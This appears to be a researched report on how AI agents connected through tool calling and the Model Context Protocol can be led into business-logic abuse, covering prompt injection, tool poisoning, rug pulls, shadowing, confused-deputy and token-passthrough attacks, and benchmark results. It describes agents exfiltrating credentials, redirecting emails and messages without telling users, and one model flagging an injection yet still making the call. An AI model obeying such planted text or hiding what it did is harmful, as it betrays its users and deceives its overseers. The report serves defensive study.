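# Business-logic abuse by AI agents through tool calling and the Model Context Protocol

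## What is business-logic abuse, and how do AI agents reach business systems?

Business-logic abuse means using a system's permitted operations to get a result that its rules are meant to prevent. Suppose a shop's software accepts discount codes but never checks whether a customer has already used one. A customer could send five valid requests with the same code and buy goods at a price the shop never meant to offer, without breaking into the system.

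Online shops have dealt with this problem for years, since before today's AI, but the requests can now come from AI agents. An agent is a language model running in software that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools. Companies are connecting agents to the systems that hold their orders, customer records and payments, many of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An agent with a valid login can send the same five requests, either because someone led it to do so or because it misread a rule.

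### Valid requests, forbidden results

Database injection, by contrast, exploits a coding flaw. An attacker types database commands into an input field such as a search box, and careless code passes them to the database as if the programmer had written them. The mistake is in a particular line of code, and programmers fix it in much the same way in every application, by having the program send its commands and the user's data to the database separately. O'Reilly's *Business Logic Vulnerabilities*, a chapter in a web security handbook, contrasts common flaws of this kind, which have a consistent form and consistent defences, with vulnerabilities unique to a single application.

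The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks. Its *Business logic vulnerability* attributes most security problems to a broken or missing control, such as a login check. It defines business-logic vulnerabilities, by contrast, as ways of using an application's "legitimate processing flow" that harm the organisation. For example, a shop might hand over a product before verifying the payment, or nobody might review transactions above $2,000. Forcing a way through a password-recovery scheme does not qualify, however much it harms the business. OWASP's rule of thumb is that a flaw is probably one of business logic if nobody can see it without understanding the business.

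This also makes such flaws hard to detect automatically. MITRE's *Business Logic Errors*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that they "typically involve legitimate use of the application's functionality". For example, a shop lets customers add the same kettle to a basket twice but probably doesn't mean to let them apply the same discount code twice, and a scanner can't tell the two apart without the shop's terms. OWASP judged these flaws far less common than the ones on its main Top Ten list, but often easy to exploit because the attacker needs no special tools. In June 2025 it published a separate list for them, as Williams (2025) reported in *OWASP unveils first top 10 business logic abuse threats list*.

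### A hypothetical returns assistant

Take a hypothetical online shop that runs a returns assistant, an agent that deals with customers who want their money back. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase and never above the price paid. The assistant has four tools:

- look up an order
- issue a refund
- change an address
- send an email

A human returns clerk would need all four. Abuse in this shop might be a refund on day 45, or a refund of $60 for a kettle that cost $40. The $60 request is for a real order and a positive amount, and the payment system can carry it out, so it breaks only the shop's own rule.

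The shop can put that rule in the model's instructions, in the program that offers the refund tool, or in the order system behind that program. A rule in code applies to every call that passes through the code, while a rule in the instructions applies only when the model follows it.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes how MCP divides work among three kinds of program: hosts, clients, and servers. The host is the AI application, in this case the shop's chat software. It connects to the model, keeps the conversation, and handles permissions and consent. The host runs one or more MCP clients, each of which connects to exactly one MCP server. The server offers tools and may run on the same machine as the host or be reached over the internet.

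By design, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This makes sense for privacy, since a program that sends email does not need the customer's complaint history, but it makes business rules harder to enforce. The server behind the refund tool receives a function name and some arguments, without the conversation that produced them. It can compare the amount with the price paid, but it cannot check whether the customer ever said that the kettle was broken.

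The client sends the server a listing request to find out which tools it offers. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description, and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The tool description is text from the server that tells the model what the tool does and when to use it. The host gives the model these entries, which are its only introduction to the tools. The list can change over time, and a server may show different tools to different callers depending on their permissions.

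Servers can now supply more than names and short descriptions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, observed in *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) that these don't cover how to handle specific cases. It therefore lets servers also publish "skills", which are longer guidance such as step-by-step workflows that Claude loads when a task calls for them. As a result, the server's author writes a growing share of the model's input.

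### One refund, step by step

A tool call is a structured request in which a model names a function and its arguments, and software then runs that function. Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) server works with the shop's order system through its API, an interface that lets other programs use the system.

| Step | What happens | What determines it |
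|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client fetches the tool list from the server | Code |
| 2 | The host gives the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and the tool list | Code |
| 3 | The model selects the order-lookup tool and fills in the order number | Model |
| 4 | The client sends the tool call to the server | Code |
| 5 | The server checks the call and queries the order system's API | Code |
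| 6 | The API returns the purchase date and price, which travel back through server and client to the model | Code |
| 7 | The model judges whether the order qualifies, selects the refund tool and fills in an amount | Model |
| 8 | The host may ask a person to approve; the call then follows the same route, and the shop's payment system pays | Code, plus a person if the host asks one |
| 9 | The model reads the result and writes a reply to the customer | Model |

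The model picks a tool, an order number and an amount and writes them out as text, and ordinary code then acts on the order system using those choices. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them based on the context and the user's prompts. In a conventional web shop, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. For example, the refund page might open only from an eligible order, with the amount already filled in. An agent works out the sequence anew for each customer, so any rule that existed only in the layout of those pages no longer applies.

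The server's checks at step 5 are therefore important. Under the specification, servers must validate all inputs, implement proper access controls and limit the rate of calls. Schema validation can confirm that the refund amount is a number or that it stays under a fixed ceiling, but to compare it with what this customer paid for the kettle, the server or the system behind it has to look up the order.

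The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification lists "business logic errors" among the errors that a server should report in the result of a tool call, so that the model can correct itself and try again. In its example, a travel tool rejects a departure date in the past and supplies today's date. In the shop, a $60 request that failed the comparison would return an error, and the model could ask for $40 instead. If nobody has written the comparison, the server returns no error and the shop pays out the $60.

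The remaining check is the person at step 8. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA), quotes the MCP documentation's statement that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles". With the returns assistant, the user is also the customer, so asking him to confirm his own refund guards against a misunderstanding but does not protect the shop. For that, a member of staff would need to approve the payment.

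### Access tokens and scopes

At step 5 the server must also check whether the caller may use the tool at all. It usually does this with an access token, a credential sent with the request. The token's scope is the set of operations it permits.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) adapts OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one application limited access to a user's account on another. An authorization server, which may belong to a separate organisation, prompts the user for consent where necessary and issues a token. The MCP client attaches this token to every request. The MCP server must check the token and accept it only if it is valid and the authorization server issued it for that MCP server. If the token is genuine but its scope is too narrow, the MCP server should specify the scope it needs, and the client can request a wider token. The Agentic AI Foundation, which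 now oversees MCP, adds that the MCP server enforces its own local policy in addition to the scopes.

The shop's refund rule belongs in that local policy because a scope is usually too coarse to express it. A token might permit the assistant to read orders and issue refunds, but it would allow the $60 refund as well as the $40 one. To block the larger refund, the shop needs code that checks the price.

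Some deployments lack even the coarse check. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that the host starts on its own machine normally takes its credentials from the local environment instead. The NSA found in May 2026 that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often do not distinguish permission to read a record from permission to change or delete one.

### From 2024 to the 2026-07-28 revision

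MCP began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra proposed it to Justin Spahr-Summers, and Anthropic released it as open source that November. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) date the main steps since then in *Two Years of MCP Builders*. A revision in March 2025 added remote servers and authorization, and one in June 2025 let servers ask the user for missing information. Further revisions followed in November 2025 and July 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic had set up the fund with its competitor OpenAI and the payments company Block, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

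The current revision is named for its date, 2026-07-28. Its largest change is that it removes protocol sessions. Previously, a client and a remote server opened with a handshake, the server could issue a session number, and the client repeated that number in every later request (Park, 2026, *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers*). This tended to tie each client to the one machine that held its session, which is awkward for a service running on hundreds of machines. Now every request carries what the server needs to process it, so any machine can answer. A server that has to keep track of a shopping basket issues a state handle, an identifier that the model passes back with later calls. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, welcomed the openness of this arrangement but warned that it puts more responsibility on the people who write tools.

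A smaller change may matter for security. Each web request now carries the tool's name in its header, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. A gateway, which is software between agents and tools that can check, block and record each call, can therefore identify which tool an agent is calling without opening the message.

The revision also tightened authorization, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). When an authorization response names its issuer, the client must check that the name matches the authorization server it meant to use. The client must also keep its credentials for each authorization server separate and never present one server's credentials to another. These rules close gaps that arise when one client uses many servers. They cover who issued a credential and where it is valid, but not what a caller with a valid credential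 may do with a refund tool. Authorization as a whole is still optional.

### How widely companies use it

MCP's software development kits had more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, compared with about 90 million in November 2025. Soria Parra and Delimarsky put the total since launch at 5 billion. Download counts overstate the use of any software because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the counts are better evidence of growth than of the number of users.

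Server counts have a similar weakness, because a listing doesn't show that anyone uses the server. The official MCP registry listed 64,935 servers on November 15, 2026, according to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an independent tracker updated monthly. Anthropic's own directory for Claude had just over 950 in July 2026, but Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that millions of people use those servers every day.

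Fewer figures are available for actual tool calls, but they also show growth. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January. The multiple is that large partly because the January count was low. The post also reports that Resend, an email-sending service, passed a million MCP calls in a single month.

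Many of these servers can take actions as well as look things up. With Shopify's, Claude can design and update a merchant's online store. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that Carta, which keeps companies' share registers, plans a server that will help Claude draft and issue equity from an uploaded document. Issuing shares on the wrong terms is a more serious mistake than returning a wrong search result, because it creates a legal problem rather than just wasting a user's time.

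### Prompt injection

An access token gives a server some assurance about who is calling, but a model has no equally dependable way to identify the source of each part of its input. The host combines the shop's instructions, the customer's message, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls into one long text. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. The NSA warns that a downstream agent may treat tool results as "executable prompts rather than passive content".

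Prompt injection resembles database injection in both name and cause, since in each a machine treats data as a command. The remedy for database injection is to send commands and data through separate channels, which does not work for a language model because it reads both in a single sequence. Training can make the model better at keeping them apart but does not guarantee that it will.

In the hypothetical shop, the order record returned at step 6 might include a note that the customer typed at checkout. The order system only stores the note, but the model reads it alongside the shop's own instructions. If the model treats the note as one of those instructions and issues a refund, the token is valid, the arguments fit the schema, and the payment system pays as designed. Business-logic abuse doesn't require an injection, since a customer can ask the agent for too much and get it. But injection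 also lets people who never speak to the agent influence what it does. Injected text can also arrive in tool descriptions, which the model receives before the customer writes anything.

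## How can a tool's own description mislead an agent?

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. Suppose the hypothetical shop gives its returns assistant a fifth tool, from an outside company, that quotes prices for return postage. The tool's description should explain how to get a quote. If the description also contains a sentence about refunds, the model reads that sentence alongside the shop's own refund rules. The postage company then has some influence over a payment tool that its server has no connection to.

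### Why documentation can act as a command

The Model Context Protocol specification calls a tool's description a "human-readable description of functionality". It warns clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional properties describing its behavior, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The warning does not mention descriptions.

A host can't simply tell the model to ignore instructions in tool descriptions, because legitimate descriptions contain many of them. "Look up the order before using this tool" is both documentation and a command, and the model has to follow it to do the job properly. A malicious instruction has the same form and reaches the model the same way, so the model can only judge it by its content.

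In *Jumping the line*, the security company Trail of Bits describes how a server can influence the model before anyone calls one of its tools, a problem it calls "line jumping". This weakens two of MCP's protections. MCP asks for the user's consent before a tool call, but a tool's description takes effect earlier, when the client fetches the tool list. MCP also keeps servers apart, but the model reads text from all of them, so it can follow one server's instructions by calling another server's tools. In the shop, the postage tool might never run, so the logs would show an odd refund but no call to the server that caused it.

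In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of eleven frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and traced each tool description from the server's response to the model's input. None of the frameworks checked the descriptions along the way. Descriptions of individual arguments also reach the model unchecked, so a reviewer who reads only a tool's main description can miss poisoned text.

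### Rug pulls and shadowing

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) gave tool poisoning its name. The security research company connected the coding application Cursor to a server with a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions that the user did not see. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read stored credentials and a private login key from the user's computer and passed them to the server in an extra argument. Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call, but its dialog hid what the arguments contained.

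In that test, the description was malicious from the start. In a "rug pull", the description is harmless when the user approves the tool, and the server's operator changes it afterwards. In "shadowing", one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs showed this by connecting Cursor to both a trusted email server and the malicious server. The agent then sent every email to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient, and never mentioned the change in its replies. The email server received well-formed requests from an authorised client.

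Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days later, described an attack that combined a rug pull with shadowing. The agent could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages through a trusted server, and it also had a fact-of-the-day tool from another server. The tool's description was harmless at installation but malicious from the second launch onwards. When the user next sent a message, the agent redirected it to the attacker's number and added the user's message history, although nobody had called the fact tool. The confirmation dialog showed a phone number and what looked like a short greeting, and the user had to scroll sideways to see the history. Running the malicious server in an isolated environment would not have prevented the attack, because the server's code did nothing harmful.

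On 30 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described the same pattern in a business process. A finance team builds an agent to handle suppliers' invoices and connects it to the list of approved suppliers, to email, and to an outside server that checks bank details. The team's service owner approves the outside server, but nobody does a separate security review. Later, a developer pushes an update that changes the tool's description but not its name or user-facing summary. When an analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier, the agent retrieves the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the outside server along with the bank details.

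The analyst sees a normal answer. The agent used an approved tool and the analyst's permissions, so every step was allowed, but the company never meant to give its unpaid invoices to an outsider. Microsoft writes that such techniques appeared against a growing range of enterprise agents in 2026. It names no affected organisation, so the invoice case is better evidence of how an attack would work than of how often one happens.

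### MCPTox and other tests of older models

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large measurement of tool poisoning. The researchers took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. For each case, they added the poisoned tool to the server's real tool list, gave the model the request, and recorded which call it produced. The poisoned tool never ran, and an attack counted as successful only if the model used a real tool for the malicious purpose.

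Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. The highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text. In 18.9% of the failures, it tried to call the poisoned tool directly, which is still unsafe even though the scoring counts it as a failed attack.

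The most successful attacks changed an argument in a call that the user had asked for. They worked 46.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for two kinds of attack that diverted the model to a different tool. A business that reviews its logs by looking for unexpected tools could miss a changed argument. The shop's logs, for example, would show the refund tool called at the usual point in the conversation, but with the wrong amount.

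These models are now old, and the figures are out of date, as is the conclusion many people drew from them that better models are easier to poison. Switching on reasoning mode in one small model, Qwen3-8B, raised its rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark that also used older models, found that the most capable ones were often the most vulnerable, with GPT-4o at nearly 100%. The explanation in both papers is that models that follow instructions more closely also follow malicious ones more closely.

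### Results for models in July 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models between 22 and 24 July 2026. They ran 45 attack scenarios through the eleven frameworks and through a direct connection to OpenAI's API. Each agent had access to a legitimate server with file and web tools and to a malicious server with poisoned metadata. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's working folder and set up a web server to record anything that reached it. They could therefore count the calls the agent carried out, whereas MCPTox recorded only the calls a model proposed.

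Attacks succeeded, meaning the agent acted on the poisoned text, in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs (22.9%). A full repeat of the experiment gave almost the same rate. Theft was confirmed in 12.1% of the successes, or about 2.8% of all valid runs, because the secret reached the recording server. In another 23.0% of the successes, the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. In the remaining 64.9%, the agent made a call the attacker wanted but nothing reached the recording server, mostly because the agent had called a stand-in tool on the malicious server that forwarded nothing.

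The rates for individual models varied far more than the average suggests. A selection:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, so more capable models are not necessarily more vulnerable. Mistral's newer models resisted less well than its older ones. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible cause of the difference is how much each provider invests in training its models to resist. They add that their scenarios come from published techniques, so similar attacks may have appeared in some models' training data. Models that did well here may not resist unpublished attacks as well.

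Claude Sonnet 5 failed ten times. In four of those cases it identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the call, so a warning in the model's reply does not prove that it refused the call.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% here. The two studies used different attacks and counted success differently, and the provider may have served different versions of the model. With a gap this large, rates from different benchmarks are not comparable, so a buyer should compare models only within one test.

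The choice of framework made much less difference. Nine of the twelve set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the lower rates elsewhere were accidental. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it does not allow two tools with the same name, which happened to block some of the scenarios. AG2's rate was 4.6% because the component that executes calls rarely completed the outgoing request.

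Better models may not be enough to stop attacks that exploit how tools are registered. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied WebMCP, a browser-based variant of MCP, with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The success of attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description depended heavily on the model. One such attack succeeded 78% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 38% against Claude Opus 4.6. Two attacks that exploited tool registration averaged success rates of 94% and 100%, close to the 100% that both had reached against older models.

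### Seven applications compared

A finished application can add checks that a framework lacks. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven applications with built-in MCP clients in November 2025, trying four poisoned tools on each. The tools were meant to read private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and run a script from the internet.

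Of the 28 combinations, 16 were rated safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. Four of the unsafe results came from Cursor, and the fifth came from Cline, a coding assistant that blocked the other three attacks but ran the script. Five of the seven applications did not check descriptions automatically, and the other two did some checking. Much of the protection came from the model. Claude Desktop, for instance, kept the private files safe because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to read them. Two of the safe results for the deceptive link came from applications that run in a text terminal, where the attack could not produce a clickable link.

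Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their design supports this only weakly, because the applications did not all run the same model and the comparison uses only one verdict per combination. Shaikh and Montaruli, who crossed models with frameworks systematically, found that the model mattered most. The two findings are compatible, since frameworks pass text along while applications also control what the user sees and approves. The versions Huang and colleagues compared are a year old, and their makers may have changed them since.

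### Showing people the description, and scanning it

Invariant Labs recommended that applications show users the full description and mark which parts the model can see. This makes it harder to hide text from users, but they still have to read it. Huang and colleagues note that Cline and Claude Code display descriptions on their settings pages during set-up, but that users typically don't see the complete text when a tool is called. People who approve many calls a day also stop reading them. Trail of Bits adds that users often consult an assistant about subjects they don't know well, which makes them less able to spot a bad command.

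In the returns shop, the user is the customer, so a member of staff has to read the tool descriptions before the server goes live. Microsoft advises companies to review changes to a production tool's metadata as strictly as changes to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that checks tool descriptions for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. The other 25 used wording its patterns did not cover or placed the malicious text outside the description. The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of them because they pointed the model to another tool by name, as good documentation often does.

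Nobody has clearly accepted responsibility for checking. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit said that protection against rug pulls is the host's responsibility. LangChain, a popular framework, replied that its library is supposed to pass the information on unchanged. Microsoft said of its AutoGen framework that the attacker must already control the server and that AutoGen's documentation treats MCP servers as trusted.

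The vendors have a point that a company that installs a malicious server has already made a mistake, but a shop that approves a postage tool has agreed only to receive postage quotes, not to let the supplier influence refunds. For now, the company that deploys the agent has to do the checking itself.

### Pinning the approved version

Pinning is the direct remedy for a rug pull. When someone approves a tool, the client stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the description and schema, and recomputes it each time it fetches the tool list. If the hash has changed, the client blocks the tool until someone has read the new text. Invariant Labs recommended this in its first disclosure, and Trail of Bits advised alerting someone whenever a description changes. The check adds little work, since the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested fetch the list at most once per session. The client must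 keep the hashes between sessions, or it would miss a change like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, which appeared at the second launch.

MCP provides only a notice when a server's tool list changes. The specification says a server that supports these notices should send them to subscribed clients, but an operator planning a rug pull can leave them out. To guard against this, a client has to compare each tool with its earlier version. It should fingerprint each tool separately, because the list can legitimately differ between callers.

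Pinning cannot help if the description was already malicious when someone approved it. It also doesn't check tool results, and the operator of a remote server can change what the code does without changing the description. Honest suppliers update their descriptions too, so someone has to review each update. A team that approves every update without reading it is in the same position as Microsoft's finance team.

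### Signatures and AttestMCP

A digital signature does more than a stored fingerprint because it also ties the tool definition to a publisher. The publisher signs the definition with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone else alters the definition, the check fails. Signing therefore stops an impostor from publishing under a known publisher's name, and the buyer knows whom to hold responsible.

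A valid signature does not show that a tool's description is trustworthy, because the key's owner can sign a malicious one too. In Microsoft's invoice case, the malicious description arrives as an update to the approved server. If the supplier's normal release process signed updates, this one would also have a valid signature.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension that adds several such checks to MCP. An outside authority issues each server a certificate listing the capabilities it may use, such as offering tools. Every message carries a code that authenticates the sender. The client can distinguish a server's requests from the user's, and the user must approve any flow of data from one server to another.

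Maloyan and Namiot tested the extension on 847 attack scenarios with five MCP servers and three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B). The attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message. The malicious text arrived in retrieved documents, tool results, and requests that servers sent to the model, but never in a tool description, so the result is only indirect evidence about tool poisoning.

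The numbers also need some care:

| Type of attack | Plain MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Injection through retrieved content | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Injection through servers' requests to the model | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall, as reported | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The overall figures don't quite match the rows above them. If both columns used the same mix of scenarios, any mix that averages 52.8% before would average at least 13.8% after.

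The paper's headline may combine the security of AttestMCP's strict setting with the convenience of its default one. Its figure for attacks that spread between servers is 8.7%, which the paper elsewhere gives as the rate under a strict ban on passing data between servers. Under that ban, agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks, down from 94.2%. By default, AttestMCP asks the user instead, and the paper reports a rate of 31.7% for that setting, with 87.4% of tasks completed.

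Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to malicious text in content that the agent had good reason to retrieve. They also note that AttestMCP does not address malicious content from a server with a valid certificate, or users installing a malicious server that never joined the scheme. In their measurements, they assumed that users read each approval request carefully, and they did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

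A mark of trust might even make people less careful. In *When the Manual Lies*, attacks through a familiar, trusted tool succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a newly introduced one. Those tests used older models and did not involve signatures, but a reviewer who sees a valid certificate could easily trust a tool too readily in the same way.

To check whether a tool's description is honest, someone has to compare it with what the tool does. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) mentions one proposal, TRUSTDESC, which replaces the publisher's description with one generated automatically from the tool's code. But a company that connects to a remote server usually can't see that code, and even if the supplier shares it, the company can't easily confirm that the server is running the same code.

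A price check in the shop's refund server doesn't depend on tool descriptions, so it would block an inflated refund whatever text led the model to attempt it. It would still let through a $40 refund that no customer had requested.

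## How does an agent end up using its authority for the wrong person?

A $40 refund that no customer requested can pass every check on the price, the date and the access token. The returns assistant is authorized to issue refunds, but it issued this one because of text from someone who isn't. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, which is decades older than language models and occurs when a program uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

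### A compiler and a billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the problem with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there.

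Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to it. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

The operating system checked permissions correctly, but it checked the compiler's permissions, and the customer was the one who had no right to the file. Hardy considered adding a check to the compiler and found a problem with each version:

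- It could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there.
- It could refuse to write debugging output to its own directory, but some people had legitimate access to that directory.
- It could refuse to touch the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct at first. It became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

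Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to state which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between them. The compiler could then open the debugging file with only the customer's authority, and the operating system would deny access if the customer had named the billing file. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the fix didn't extend easily to things other than files.

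Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file instead of typing a file name. He couldn't give it a capability for the billing file because he wouldn't have one.

Agent systems can separate authority from requests in the same way, and in more places:

| Case | Who holds the authority | Who supplies the request | Missing check |
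|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy's compiler | The compiler | A customer who names a file | May this customer write to the file? |
| Proxy with an earlier consent | The proxy, which the user once approved | An attacker's client | Did the user approve this client? |
| Token passthrough | The user, through a genuine token | Whoever presents the token | Is the token meant for this server? |
| State handle | The server, which controls every user's data | Whoever presents the handle | Does the handle belong to the caller? |
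| Model reading a stranger's text | The agent, through the user's account | The stranger | Whose text led to this call? |

### A proxy that reuses an earlier consent

An MCP proxy server connects MCP clients to another company's API. Suppose the shop's bookkeeper uses one to connect her AI application to an online accounting service. The proxy identifies itself to the accounting service with the same client ID for every MCP client. When the bookkeeper first connects, she approves the proxy's access on the accounting service's consent screen. The service then stores a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to approve it again.

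The cookie records her consent to the proxy, which may serve many clients. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this. He registers his own client with the proxy and sends the bookkeeper a link that starts a login for that client. When she opens it, the accounting service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The proxy then sends the attacker's address an authorization code, which he can exchange for an access token. This lets him act as the bookkeeper in the accounting service, although she never approved his client.

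The attack works only if the proxy uses one client ID for everyone, lets new clients register themselves, and doesn't ask for consent itself, and the accounting service remembers earlier consent. The proxy's operator usually can't change the accounting service's cookies, so the MCP documentation makes the proxy responsible for preventing the attack. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the user to the accounting service's login page. For a new client, the proxy must first show its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it requests, and the address that will receive the credentials. The proxy must not set the cookie that marks the user's approval until she agrees, because an attacker could otherwise bypass the page.

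The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecated the registration method that this attack uses, although the method still works for older systems. Under its replacement, a client identifies itself with a web address where its developer publishes a description of it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* explains that this address does not always prove who the client is. If a client receives its authorization code on the user's computer, an impostor there can supply a legitimate developer's address, and the consent page will show that developer's name. Asking the user to approve each client separately stops the silent login, but the user can still approve the wrong program.

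### Token passthrough

An access token can specify its audience, the server that should accept it. In token passthrough, an MCP server accepts a token without checking its audience and forwards the token to the API behind the server.

Suppose the same authorization server issues tokens for the shop's newsletter service and its refund server. If the refund server checks only that a token is genuine, someone who breaks into the newsletter service can collect customers' tokens and present them to the refund server. The problem is worse if the refund server forwards the tokens to the order system, which may accept them as already checked. The order system's logs may also show the request as coming from a source other than the refund server, so staff investigating an odd refund could start in the wrong place.

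Under the Model Context Protocol authorization rules, a server must accept only tokens meant for it and must not pass on any others. To call another API, it must use a separate token from that API's authorization server. When a client requests a token, it must name the MCP server it wants to reach, but naming the server restricts the token only if the authorization server supports this feature.

These rules are harder to follow when nobody is present to log in. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) discusses a proposal for the server to reject the caller's token and return a link to a login page. Scheduled jobs and agents that call other agents can't open the link in a browser, and company networks often keep internal services isolated.

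The server could instead use its own account with the order system, so that no customer has to log in. But that account would probably cover every customer's orders, so the server would have to work out whose order each caller may change. That would put it in much the same position as Hardy's compiler.

### Is a stolen state handle a credential?

The July 2026 revision of MCP removed protocol sessions, so a shop's server may now identify a shopping basket by a state handle. If someone else obtains or guesses the handle, a server that doesn't check whose basket it is may let that person change it.

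Some security writers describe this as a consequence of the new design. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, writes that a handle "planted or read via prompt injection is a valid credential". Pik (2026) made a similar argument before the release, in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*. She pointed out that the model never saw the old session number, which travelled outside the conversation, while a handle can end up in a shared transcript or a support ticket. Pik works for Backslash, which sells security software for the computers that run agents.

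Under the security guidance that accompanies the Model Context Protocol specification, servers "MUST NOT treat possession of a state handle as authentication", and those that implement authorization must verify every request. The guidance also recommends, but does not require, storing each handle with its owner's identity. The server should take that identity from the verified token and refuse the handle from anyone else. In a shop that does this, knowing another customer's basket number isn't enough to change the basket.

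Kale's statement is therefore true only of some servers. According to Pik's own post, a stolen handle works if the server fails to check it against the caller's identity. But authorization is optional in MCP, and a server without it has no identity to check. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions, Alexander (2026) acknowledges that anyone who has the handle can use it on such a server. He recommends long random handles that expire, like password-reset links. This is reasonable for a temporary shopping basket, but a shop shouldn't let anyone issue refunds with only a handle.

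The old sessions were not safe by default either. Alexander notes that part of MCP's Python development kit routed requests by session number without checking that the caller had started the session, so another logged-in user with the number could take over the session. He argues that handles carry a similar risk but appear in more places. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, agree that removing sessions eliminates the old attack, but add that each server's developers must now build the protection themselves. SecurityWeek also places the added risk in the servers people build on the protocol.

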